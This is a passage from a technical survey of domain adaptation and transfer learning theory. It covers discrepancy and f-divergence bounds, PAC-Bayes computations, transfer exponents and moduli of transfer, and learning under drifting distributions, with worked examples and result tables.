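Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2019) also objected to the supremum over all pairs. In *Adaptation Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, they modified a method that reweights the source examples to minimise the discrepancy from the target. Their version first collects plausible labelling rules, which are those with a small loss on the reweighted source. It then chooses separate weights for each candidate predictor h, so that h's weighted source loss is halfway between the smallest and largest target losses it could have if one of these rules were true.

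Suppose the bridge has no noise and the plausible rules are those within a distance r of β. For any candidate, the weighted loss then differs from the true target loss by at most 4s²r, or 400r. With r = 0.03 this is 12, compared with 396. This result requires separate weights for each candidate, because with one set of weights for all candidates the supremum would still include the pair of β and −β.

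The final guarantee has the same form as Mansour and colleagues' bound for ridge regression, but with the new distance under the square root and an added term for the distance from the true target rule to the nearest plausible one. This term again depends on target labels. Cortes and colleagues suggest using a small labelled target sample to choose r.

### Versions based on f-divergences

An *f-divergence*, such as KL divergence, averages a convex function of the density ratio. It also equals a supremum over all functions of the input. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna et al., 2021) makes it depend on the hypothesis class by allowing only the losses between h and other predictors in that supremum. The proof needs an absolute value inside the supremum, but the paper's training method omits it.

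In 2024, Wang and Mao, in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, pointed out an error in the earlier theory. Acuna and colleagues had claimed that their distance never exceeds the ordinary f-divergence, but with the absolute value it can. When Wang and Mao trained networks with the absolute value included, the estimated distance exploded. Their own distance leaves it out and allows the loss to be rescaled. For KL divergence and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

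target risk ≤ source risk + √(2D) + λ,

where D is the new distance. In the threshold example D is 0.153, and the bound of 0.56 is worse than the original 0.51. (Hoeffding's lemma allows √(D/2) instead, which would give 0.29.) They also prove a localised version without the square root, which gives about 0.03.

These distances did improve training. On Office-Home, a collection of 15,500 images in four styles such as clip art and photographs, Wang and Mao report the following average accuracies for transfer from one style to another:

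| Training method | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Source data only | 46.1% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 57.6% |
| Margin disparity discrepancy | 68.1% |
| Acuna and colleagues' f-divergence method | 68.5% |
| Wang and Mao's method, with KL divergence in both directions | 70.2% |

A distance can be a good training objective even if the bound it comes from is vacuous, so these results do not show how tight the bounds are.

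### Computing the bounds for image classifiers

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveys 25 bounds and finds that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, usually some form of λ. Many also involve a supremum over the hypothesis class, which is intractable for neural networks. Localised distances have the same problem, because finding all the networks with a low source error is generally hard.

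They computed four bounds on two tasks they built to be favourable. In both, the source contains every kind of image found in the target, and the largest density ratio is about 11.

- The first task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, a version with coloured backgrounds. In the source, the share of MNIST-M images rose from 1/12 for the digit 0 to 10/12 for the digit 9. The target had the remaining images.
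- The second was to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. The source combined one hospital data set with 20% of another, and the target was the remaining 80% of the second.

They used a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. To get sampling terms they could compute, they used *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The sampling term grows with the KL divergence between this distribution and a *prior*, a distribution chosen without using the data on which the bound is evaluated.

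| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Result with an informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the change in how often two random networks disagree, plus a term that requires target labels | Tightest |
| Importance weighting | Weights the source examples, and multiplies the sampling term by the largest density ratio | Close second |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies both the sampling term and part of the source error by the largest density ratio | Generally looser than the first two |
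| Maximum mean discrepancy | Adds the largest difference between the two tasks in the average of a smooth function | Dominated by the distance early in training |

With an ordinary prior, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, and the sampling terms accounted for much of the excess. The KL divergence is large because the weights of a trained network are far from any prior chosen without data. A maximum density ratio of 11 makes this worse because it multiplies the sampling term, turning 0.05 into 0.55. Multiplying by the ratio was right for the scaled Gaussians, where it applied to a small source error, but here it also applies to a large sampling term.

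An *informed prior* reduces the KL divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson trained each network for one epoch on part of the source data, often 30%, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data and evaluated the bounds on the part they had not used for the prior. This brought some bounds below 1. The importance-weighted bound was the tightest of those that need no target labels.

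When the KL divergence is close to zero, that bound is little more than the error on reweighted source images not used to fit the prior, much like an ordinary held-out test. It also requires the density ratios, which Breitholtz and Johansson treated as known because they had mixed the data sets themselves. In practice, a learner would have to estimate them from images, and small errors could change the bound considerably.

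Networks trained to align the two tasks have a similar problem with sample size. Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, prove that the number of examples sufficient for such networks grows with the square of their depth and width.

### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg avoided the supremum over the class in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). For any predictor h and true labelling rule y*,

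target error = source error + [ Q(h ≠ y*) − P(h ≠ y*) ].

They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. The critic's gap replaces the unknown gap in brackets. The substitution is valid if the critic's gap is at least as large as that of the true rule. They consider this assumption reasonable because the critic is trained to disagree with h on the target, whereas the true rule was not chosen in response to h. The bound contains no λ, and it was consistently non-vacuous on image classifiers.

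The word "almost" in the title refers to this assumption, which can fail. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the representation makes the two tasks indistinguishable, so a critic that takes only the representation as input has a gap of zero. The bound would then be close to zero, although the predictor is wrong on every target input.

A poorly trained critic causes the same kind of failure. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the loss functions used to train critics in place of the 0-1 loss may not lead to the largest gap. If the critic's gap is too small, the bound looks tighter but may be below the true error.

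### Certifying a low error or abstaining

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and either returns a predictor or rejects the target data. Any predictor it returns must have small target error, up to an allowance that depends on λ. The learner must also accept with high probability when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, so that it cannot simply reject everything.

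Suppose there is no noise and the source data have narrowed the true threshold to between 0.48 and 0.52. The learner can then count how many target inputs fall in that interval. If 4% do, any threshold in the interval has a target error of at most about 4%, whatever the distance between the two distributions. If most do, the learner should abstain. The guarantee still needs λ, because the count doesn't measure changes in the labelling rule.

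Finding where the remaining predictors disagree is much harder with many inputs. The 2023 work gives efficient algorithms for classes such as linear classifiers when the source inputs are Gaussian. These algorithms are allowed to reject a harmless shift, such as the tenfold change of scale for classifiers through the origin.

Two later papers reduced these limitations. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave efficient tests for a discrepancy localised around the learner's own classifier. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave algorithms that still accept after a moderate shift.

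### Non-vacuous bounds with labels from every task

In 2025, researchers obtained informative bounds for deep networks in multi-task learning. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, bound the average risk over n tasks with m examples each by

average training error + √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2mn ),

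where B is the number of bits needed to describe all n networks together. The bound contains no distance between tasks. If the tasks have little in common, their networks need a longer description and the bound gets worse, but it remains valid.

Building every network from the same few directions in the space of weights, learned from all the tasks, shortens the description. One experiment used 30 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels, 2,000 examples of each, and a network with 21,840 weights. Storing each weight of a single network in 32 bits would make the square-root term about 11. With shared directions, 950 numbers describe all 30 networks, and at 32 bits each the term is about 0.42. Rounding and compressing the numbers reduces it further.

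They also computed bounds for a new task whose network uses the directions learned from the earlier tasks. Every value in the table is an upper bound on an error rate:

| Tasks and network | Each task alone | All tasks together | New task, no transfer | New task, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels, convolutional | 0.612 | 0.196 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| MNIST, permuted labels, convolutional | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.581 | 0.497 |
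| Folktables (tabular data), fully connected | 0.566 | 0.388 | 0.548 | 0.401 |
| Products (text data), fully connected | 0.332 | 0.203 | 0.261 | 0.161 |
| Split CIFAR-10 (photographs), convolutional | 0.874 | 0.527 | 0.871 | 0.580 |
| Split CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.660 | 0.280 | 0.700 | 0.283 |
| Split CIFAR-100 (photographs), convolutional | 0.994 | 0.830 | 0.982 | 0.848 |
| Split CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.911 | 0.606 |

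All the bounds are below 1, but some are still weak. The Folktables tasks are binary, and without sharing, their error bounds are above 0.5, the expected error of random guessing.

The two MNIST experiments also show that the distance between inputs may be a poor predictor of how much transfer helps. Permuting the labels leaves the images unchanged, so every distance between the inputs is zero, yet transfer lowers the bound only from 0.581 to 0.497. Shuffling the pixels changes the images, but transfer lowers the bound much more, from 0.604 to 0.151.

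These bounds use the learner's training error on labelled examples of the new task, so they do not solve the problem that Breitholtz and Johansson studied. The earlier tasks help by supplying directions that shorten the description of the new network.

*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) extended the approach to tasks with unequal amounts of data. For a vision transformer with about 5.5 million weights, the bound on the error rate was 0.270 on CIFAR-10 tasks with three classes each, compared with about 0.667 for random guessing. On CIFAR-100 tasks with ten classes each, the bound was 0.591, compared with 0.9 for guessing.

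## Measuring how source error converts into target error (2018 to 2026)

A distance between two tasks is a single number for the whole hypothesis class. But a learner with plenty of source data returns only predictors that are nearly optimal on the source, so transfer depends on how badly any of these can do on the target. In the bridge example, a linear rule's excess risk in the storm is always a hundred times its excess risk on calm days. In 2018 Kpotufe and Martinet described cases where transfer works even though the density ratio is unbounded. In 2019 Hanneke and Kpotufe proposed a direct measure of how source error converts into target error.

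### The transfer exponent

A number ρ is a *transfer exponent* from source to target if, for some constant C, every predictor in the class satisfies

target excess risk ≤ C × (source excess risk)^(1/ρ).

If the source excess risk falls by a factor of 100, this bound on the target excess risk also falls by a factor of 100 when ρ is 1, but only by a factor of 10 when ρ is 2. If some predictor has zero excess risk on the source but not on the target, no finite ρ satisfies the bound.

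Several earlier examples have an exponent of 1. For linear classifiers through the origin on the two spheres of different radius, where the density ratio is useless, C is also 1. In the example with a true threshold of ½, C is 2. A threshold above 1 is wrong on half the target and at least a quarter of the source, so the factor of 2 still holds. For linear regression on the bridge, C is 100 for transfer from calm days to storms and 1/100 in the other direction.

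The exponent can also depend on the direction of transfer. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. The source has the same density below 0, but above 0 its density is t at input t, so it produces few inputs just above the true threshold. A learned threshold of 0.1 is then wrong on 0.5% of the source and 5% of the target. A threshold of 0.01 is wrong on 0.005% of the source and 0.5% of the target. Source error has to fall a hundredfold for target error to fall tenfold, so the exponent is 2. If the two tasks are swapped, no threshold has a larger error on the new target than on the new source, and the exponent is 1.

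Source data can even be more useful than target data, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call *super-transfer*. If the source inputs are concentrated around the true threshold, with density proportional to 1/√|t| between −1 and 1, and the target inputs are uniform on the same interval, then a threshold that is wrong on 1% of the source is wrong on only 0.02% of the target. The exponent in this case is ½. A source with less noisy labels can have the same advantage, as when the source data come from a controlled laboratory and the target data from the field.

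### What a source example is worth

How fast error falls with more data depends on the noise in the labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe this noise by a number β between 0 and 1. A predictor with excess risk ε disagrees with the best predictor on a fraction of inputs that is at most a constant times ε^β. If the labels have no noise, β is 1 and excess risk falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In the worst case, β is 0 and excess risk falls in proportion to 1/√n.

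Suppose both tasks have the same β and the best source predictor is also the best on the target. With n_P labelled source examples, n_Q labelled target examples and a class of VC dimension d, the lowest worst-case excess risk on the target is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

(d/n_P)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)) and (d/n_Q)^(1/(2 − β)).

The first term comes from using the source data alone, and the second from using the target data alone. Setting them equal and ignoring d shows that n_P source examples are worth about n_P^(1/ρ) target examples:

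| Transfer exponent | 10,000 source examples are worth | Source examples needed to replace 1,000 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 1 trillion |

The table leaves out the constant C, which can matter as much as the exponent. In the bridge example, the exponent is 1 but C is 100, so 10,000 calm-weather records are worth only about 111 storm records.

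Differences in noise between source and target also change how many target examples the source data is worth. If the source labels have no noise, the target labels have the least favourable kind of noise, and ρ is 1, then 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 million target examples, again ignoring constants.

A learner can reach these rates without knowing ρ or β. It first rules out every predictor that does clearly worse than the best one on the target data. It then picks the remaining predictor with the lowest error on the source data. The result is nearly as good as if the learner had known in advance which data set to trust.

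### The weak modulus of transfer

A power law is a convenient summary, but the relation between source and target error can have any shape. In *Help Me Help You*, first released in 2024 and revised in October 2026, Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore work with the whole curve. The *weak modulus of transfer* is

δ(ε) = sup { target excess risk of h }, over all h in the class with source excess risk at most ε.

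By definition, δ(ε) is the smallest upper bound on target excess risk that holds for every predictor with source excess risk at most ε. The table compares the modulus with the discrepancy for several pairs of tasks. The values are new calculations for ε = 0.001, with the linear rules restricted to coefficient vectors of length at most 1.

| Source and target | Discrepancy | δ(0.001) |
|---|---|---|
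| Thresholds, source between 0 and 2, target between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Bridge, calm days to storms | 396 | 0.1 |
| Bridge, storms to calm days | 396 | 0.00001 |
| Bridge, calm days before and after the change of units | 396 | 81 |
| Bridge, calm days before and after reversing every gauge | 0 | 4 |

The discrepancy is 396 for both the storm and the change of units, but the modulus is 0.1 for the storm and 81 for the change of units. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 100 in the storm and 1 after the change of units, so the modulus correctly shows that transfer works in the storm and fails after the change of units. It also shows the failure after the gauges are reversed, where the discrepancy is zero, because its definition uses the labels of both tasks, whereas the discrepancy uses only the inputs.

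Each of the older distances gives an upper bound on the modulus. With the Y-discrepancy, for example,

δ(ε) ≤ ε + Y-discrepancy + (lowest source risk − lowest target risk).

The HΔH-divergence bound has the same form, with the joint error as an additional constant. Under squared loss, the Wasserstein distance W gives δ(ε) ≤ ε + 8MLW if the predictors take values between −M and M and change by at most L per unit of distance, and if their class contains a rule that both tasks share. None of these constants depends on ε, so the bounds do not go to zero as ε does, even when the modulus does.

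Linear regression has a much better bound. Let Σ_P and Σ_Q be the matrices of average products of the inputs on the source and the target. If the learned coefficients are wrong by a vector u, the excess risk is uᵀΣ_P u on the source and uᵀΣ_Q u on the target. The largest possible ratio of the second to the first is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q. If the best source rule is also the best on the target, this gives

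δ(ε) ≤ λmax(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q) × ε.

For calm days and storms, Σ_P is I and Σ_Q is 100·I, so the factor is 100, which is exactly the true factor. If the best source rule has excess risk E on the target, the bound becomes 2λmax·ε + 2E. More source data does not reduce the 2E term. In the earlier example with slightly non-linear steel, E is 8.8.

The modulus is still a supremum, though over far fewer predictors, so it can overstate the target error of the rule a learner actually finds. Suppose only one of the ten gauges varies ten times as widely in storms. The largest eigenvalue is still 100, so with 10,000 calm-weather records the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. But least squares spreads its error evenly over the ten coefficients, and only one of them multiplies larger readings, so the expected excess risk in the storm is (100 + 9)/9,989, or about 0.011.

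In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020) prove a lower bound on target error for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer in which one of the two layers of weights is known. They define the effective number of source examples as the actual number multiplied by the largest ratio of source to target variance in any direction. When all ten gauges vary ten times as widely in storms, the ratio is 1/100, so 10,000 calm-weather records count as 100 storm records. (Their theorem needs at least 21 coefficients in the linear case.) When only one gauge varies ten times as widely, the other nine directions have a ratio of 1, so the records count as 10,000. The largest eigenvalue would count them as 100. The exact least-squares formula makes them equivalent to about 930 storm records, so neither summary is close to the exact value when the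 scale changes unevenly.

### When combining the two data sets helps

Let ε_P and ε_Q be the excess risks a learner can reach on each task from that task's own data. If all we know about the relation between the tasks is the weak modulus, the best rate that anyone can guarantee on the target is

min { ε_Q, δ(ε_P) },

up to constants. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove this for classification, under mild conditions on the shape of the modulus, and a similar result for linear regression. It means that a learner who ignores the less useful data set does about as well as one who combines them.

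Fitting one rule to both data sets has a modest benefit that the constant hides. With 10,000 calm-weather records and 100 storm records, a rule fitted to either data set alone has an excess risk of about 0.1 in the storm, while a rule fitted to both has about 0.05. For records like these, which differ only in scale, fitting both together can at best roughly halve the error obtained from the better data set alone.

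In some problems the two data sets complement each other, and the benefit is much larger. The following example adapts one from *Help Me Help You*. Suppose an engineer wants a rule that uses only one of two gauges, A and B, and that the deck's movement is A's reading plus noise. On an old bridge the gauges are mounted side by side and always show the same reading. On a new bridge they are far apart and vary independently. The readings and the noise all have variance 1. A rule that multiplies one reading by c then has these excess risks:

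| Rule | Old bridge | New bridge |
|---|---|---|
| c × A | (1 − c)² | (1 − c)² |
| c × B | (1 − c)² | 1 + c² |

With 10,000 records from the old bridge, the engineer knows that c is close to 1, with an excess risk of about 0.0001, but cannot tell which gauge to use. The weak modulus is at least 2, because the rule 1 × B is perfect on the old bridge and has an excess risk of 2 on the new one. (The paper gives 1 as the limit of the modulus for small ε, but its own formula gives 2.) With 50 records from the new bridge alone, the engineer can almost certainly tell that A is the right gauge, but can estimate c only well enough for an excess risk of about 0.02. With both data sets, the engineer can use the new records to choose the gauge and the old ones to estimate c. The excess risk is then 0.0001, 200 times lower than with the new records alone.

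The *strong modulus of transfer* captures this benefit. In simplified form, it is

δ(ε₁, ε₂) = sup { target excess risk of h }, over all h with target excess risk at most ε₁ and source excess risk at most ε₂.

It is at most the smaller of ε₁ and δ(ε₂). On the two bridges it is much smaller, because any limit ε₁ below 1 excludes every rule that uses gauge B. In classification, gauge B would be a *spurious feature*, such as the background colour of a photograph, which predicts the label in the source data but not in the target.

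The benefit disappears if the engineer may use both gauges at once. The old records then determine only the sum of the two coefficients, because the gauges always agree in those records. The new records must determine how the sum is split between A and B, and with 50 of them the excess risk is again about 0.02. Without the old records, it would be about 0.04.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the strong modulus is at least min{ε_Q, δ(ε_P)} whenever the loss is convex and the class contains every weighted average of its members, as with squared loss and linear rules. If one predictor does well on both tasks and another does well only on the source, every weighted average of the two also does well on the source. As the weight shifts from the first predictor to the second, the target excess risk rises continuously and passes through ε_Q. Some weighted average is therefore good enough on the source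 and has a target excess risk of exactly ε_Q, which gives the bound.

This is consistent with the large savings in linear regression from shared features or known transformations. After the change of units, an engineer who knows that only the scale of the readings has changed needs about 13 new records instead of 111. The moduli compare only the risks of predictors and do not account for such knowledge. The weak modulus is at least 81, so by that measure the old records are useless.

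### Methods that waste one of the data sets

Several common ways of using two data sets fall short of these rates, even for very simple classes.

| Method | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Trains one predictor on each data set and keeps the one with fewer errors on held-out target data | Chance differences in the held-out data can hide a perfect source predictor, leaving an error of order 1/√n_Q |
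| Pooling | Trains on all the data together | If the source labels are misleading and more numerous, the predictor follows them |
| Fine-tuning | Picks, among the predictors that do well on the source, the one that does best on the target data | All the predictors that do well on the source may be bad on the target |
| Robust validation | Keeps the source predictor unless the target data clearly favour the other one | Reaches min{ε_Q, δ(ε_P)} but not the strong modulus |

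On the two bridges, the rules 1 × A and 1 × B fit the old records equally well, so robust validation has an even chance of starting from 1 × B. If it does, 1 × B clearly fits the new records badly, so the method falls back on the rule trained on 50 records and discards the accurate value of c.

Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this by keeping sets of predictors instead of single ones. For each data set, the learner keeps every predictor that the data do not rule out, then returns any predictor that is in both sets. If the sets do not overlap, it returns the predictor in the target set with the lowest source error. This method achieves the strong modulus up to constants without requiring knowledge of how the tasks are related, and it is never much worse than using the target data alone. For linear regression, the sets are convex and can be searched efficiently, but nobody has an efficient way to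 represent them for neural networks, so the method is mostly a theoretical result.

### Polynomials outside the range of the source data

The modulus describes transfer once we know the risks on both tasks. For polynomials, the inequality of Kalavasis and colleagues bounds the modulus using only the input distributions, provided that the true rule is also a polynomial and the target density is log-concave. The bound corresponds to a transfer exponent of 1 with a constant of C_k·M^(2k), where k is the degree and M is the supremum of the inverse density ratio p/q. The proof uses the squared difference between the learned polynomial and the true one, which is a polynomial of degree 2k.

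1. By an inequality of Carbery and Wright, a polynomial is rarely close to zero compared with its own average. The probability on the target that g is below some small value γ is at most 2kc × (γ / target average of g)^(1/2k), where c is a universal constant.
2. No event is more than M times as likely on the source as on the target, so on the source the probability that g is below γ is at most M times this.
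3. Choose γ so that the limit in step 2 equals ½. Then g is at least γ on half the source inputs or more, and its source average is at least γ/2.
4. By the choice of γ, the target average of g is (4kcM)^(2k) × γ, and therefore at most 2(4kcM)^(2k) times the source average.

For the scaled Gaussians, this constant grows at the right rate with one gauge but becomes far too large with ten. If all ten readings grow tenfold, the constant allows the squared error of a polynomial of degree 2 to grow by a constant times 10⁴⁰. If the learned rule differs from the truth by a multiple of the sum of the squared readings, minus 10, which averages zero on calm days, its squared error grows about 59,000-fold. For a linear rule, the factor would be 100. So the error can grow faster with a higher degree and more inputs, but the bound greatly overstates this effect here.

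The inequality can also cover tasks with no inputs in common. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target between 2 and 3, both density ratios are infinite, but the proof can compare each distribution with a third that is uniform between 0 and 3. For linear rules with a constant term, this gives a finite factor for converting source error into target error. In the true worst case, the target error is about 50 times the source error.

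The same idea applies to *truncated* data, where the learner sees an example only if its label falls in a certain range. This might happen if a recorder on the bridge stores only large movements. If the labels have Gaussian noise and each example is recorded with probability at least α, a model's mean squared error on all the data is at most C/α² times its error on the recorded data, where C is a constant. This holds for any model, because the proof treats the squared error as a polynomial in the label, not in the inputs.

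Other kinds of input and output have no such guarantee. If the coordinate x₁ is always −1 on the source and is −1 or 1 with equal probability on the target, the polynomial x₁ + 1 is zero on every source input but has a mean square of 2 on the target. For inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or 1, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore add the condition that no single coordinate has too much influence on the error. They also give a classification example much like the earlier one with a true threshold of 5. Every source input lies on the same side of the threshold, so no learner can locate it.

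The experiment compared a polynomial with a network of 110 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The true rule was the wave sin(2πx)·sin(2πy), and the training inputs had x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. Both models matched the wave on this rectangle, but only the polynomial continued it outside. The theory still applies even though the wave is not a polynomial, because a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate it closely. The paper compares the models using plots from two such rules, both smooth, which favours polynomials. It leaves open whether networks inherently fail to continue the rule outside the training region or failed here because of how they were trained.

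### What a learner has to know in advance

Kalavasis and colleagues object that we can't tell from a transfer exponent when transfer is possible. To calculate one, we would need the excess risk of every predictor in the class on both tasks, and anyone who knew these risks would already know the best target predictor.

This matters less when there is one source and a fixed class, because the methods above reach the best rate without being given the exponent. Unlabelled target inputs can replace most of the target labels if the best source predictor is also the best on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure for a learner who can buy labels from either task at different prices. The learner buys both kinds until one is enough. The source labels are enough once all classifiers with close to the lowest source error agree on nearly all target inputs. The total cost is close to the lowest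 possible, and the learner never estimates the exponent.

Not knowing the exponent becomes a serious problem when the learner must also choose the hypothesis class. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, show that the exponent can change with the class even for small neural networks. For two-layer networks of increasing width, they construct pairs of tasks whose exponents rise with width in any chosen way, while the best source predictor gets better on the target. With source data alone, the target excess risk for a class of VC dimension d is then of order

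(d/n_P)^(1/2ρ) + target excess risk of the best source predictor.

Suppose a narrow network has d = 10, an exponent of 1 and a second term of 0.1, and a wide one has d = 20, an exponent of 4 and a second term of zero. With 100,000 source examples, the formula gives 0.11 for the narrow network and 0.34 for the wide one. The wide network becomes better only after about two billion examples. A learner who knew these numbers would choose correctly, but Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can do so in general from the data alone, and that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Their method is guaranteed only to do about as well as the smallest class that contains the best source predictor, or as the target data alone if that is better.

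Having many source tasks creates a similar problem. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) assumes that one classifier is the best in the class on every task. A learner who knows the transfer exponent from each task to the target can reach an error that falls as the number of tasks grows. But if the labels are noisy and each task has only a few examples, a learner without this knowledge cannot guarantee a better rate than the target data alone would give. With β = 0.1, for example, this holds for up to 18 examples per task.

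The proof mixes a few informative tasks with a very large number of uninformative ones, in random order. Each task has so few examples that the learner cannot tell the two kinds apart. Together, the uninformative data sets outweigh the informative ones and push the learner towards the wrong classifier. The 2026 paper by Hanneke and Xu extended this impossibility result to tasks with any number of examples.

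The learner needs only a ranking of the tasks from most to least useful for the target, not the exponents. It can pool the data of the first task, the first two, the first three and so on, and for each pool keep the classifiers that don't perform clearly worse than the best. A classifier kept for every pool has nearly the best possible error. If the labels have little noise, the learner doesn't need the ranking either, because training on all the data together is close to optimal.

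With noisier labels, pooling can do harm even when there is only one source and both tasks have the same best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a pair of tasks for which 1,000 target examples alone would give an error of order 0.03, but adding 8 million source examples leaves an expected target excess risk of at least ¼. Pooling does no harm when the task with 8 million examples is the target instead. The best way to combine the data therefore depends on which task is the target, so no single pooled model is best for all tasks.

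When data arrive over time, their order may supply the ranking, if more recent examples are more useful for predicting the next one. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the error can then fall to zero even if the distribution changes by a fixed amount in total variation at every step. This requires the best classifier to stay the same and enough of the past distributions to have small transfer exponents.

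## Distance bounds carried over to sequences of tasks (1992 to 2026)

A learner that sees tasks in sequence has to decide how much past data to use. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, studied examples drawn from a distribution that changes slightly at each step, with a small limit on how much the probability of any event can change. As examples accumulate, the error bound first falls, as it would for a fixed distribution, and then levels off at a value that depends on how fast the distribution changes. More data cannot lower it further because older examples become outdated as new ones arrive.

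### How far back to look

Suppose the learner trains only on the latest r examples. Mohri and Muñoz Medina bound its excess risk by applying a distance bound to each example in this window. If the Y-discrepancy between neighbouring distributions is at most Δ, the triangle inequality limits the Y-discrepancy over i steps to iΔ. Averaged over the window, this is about rΔ/2. It counts twice, once for the learned predictor and once for the best predictor in the class. The sampling error is of order √(d/r) for a class of VC dimension d, so without constants the bound is

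√(d/r) + rΔ.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at r = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3), where it equals about 1.9 × (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and a drift of 0.0001 per step, this gives:

| Window r | Sampling error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

To halve the smallest sum, the drift would have to be eight times slower.

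Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that in the worst case no method can reach an excess risk of ε if the drift per step exceeds order ε³/d, and that a drift smaller than this by a logarithmic factor is enough to reach it. If the labelling rule is fixed and noise-free, the learner can tolerate a drift of about ε²/d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, this raises the tolerable drift from about 0.0001 to 0.001 per step.

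The added distance therefore reflects a real limit here, provided the learner knows only the speed of the drift. The labelling rule may be changing, which would make the labels on old examples wrong. But a learner that discards old data for this reason can do much worse when only the inputs change. Suppose the readings on the bridge grow evenly from calm-weather to storm size over 10,000 records, while the steel behaves as before. Least squares has an excess risk of about 0.003 in the final storm when fitted to all the records, and about 0.011 when fitted to only the last 1,000.

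The Y-discrepancy ignores drift that doesn't affect the loss of any classifier in the class. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example with points in the plane and classifiers that use only the horizontal coordinate. The points can move up or down until the L1 distance between the old and new distributions is close to 2, its maximum, while the discrepancy stays at zero.

Choosing these windows requires knowing Δ in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed this requirement. Its learner starts with the newest example and keeps doubling its window. At each stage it compares every predictor's average loss on the latest r examples with its average loss on the latest 2r. It stops when some predictor's two averages differ by more than sampling error can explain. The error is within a constant factor of what the best window would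 guarantee, although the learner never estimates the drift. For classification, the learner can find the largest difference by flipping the labels of half the examples and training a classifier on the result, but finding the best such classifier exactly is hard for many classes of predictors.

Their guarantee also replaces the sum of the steps with the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window, which can be much smaller. In their example, the labels on two short intervals flip in alternation, so the distribution moves by Δ at every step, but no distribution in the window is more than Δ from the current one. With Δ = 0.001, the older bound levels off at about 0.1 and the new one at about 0.001, ignoring constants.

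### Why many small steps can succeed where one large step fails

The drift bounds assume that every example is labelled. In *gradual domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled examples from the source, but only unlabelled inputs from a series of intermediate distributions that lead to the target. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analysed *self-training*, in which a classifier labels new inputs itself and then trains on those labels.

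Suppose each input is a single number. On the source, the inputs labelled "no" are all at −1 and those labelled "yes" are all at 1, so the learner puts its threshold at 0. Both groups then move right by 0.5 per step, reaching 1 and 3 after four steps. The old threshold now labels both groups "yes". Self-training on the target cannot correct this, because the classifier gives every input the same label.

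With the intermediate data, the learner succeeds. After the first step the groups are at −0.5 and 1.5, still on the correct sides of 0, so the learner labels them correctly and moves its threshold to the midpoint, 0.5. Three more rounds bring the threshold to 2, which separates the target groups perfectly. The sum of distances does not predict this success, since half the HΔH-divergence is ½ at every step and adds up to 2 over the four steps.

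The learner has to prefer a threshold far from both groups. After the first step, the threshold at 0 already agrees with all its own labels, so without this preference it could stay there. For linear classifiers, limiting the size of the weights has the same effect.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on portraits of American high-school seniors, which the classifier had to sort by gender. The labelled photographs were from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973.

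| Method | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Source classifier, unchanged | 75% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 77% |
| Self-training through the years between | 84% |

Without the limit on the weights, gradual self-training reached only 77% accuracy. On images of digits that slowly rotate, removing the limit lowered accuracy from 88% to 46%.

Their theorem bounds the loss after one step by

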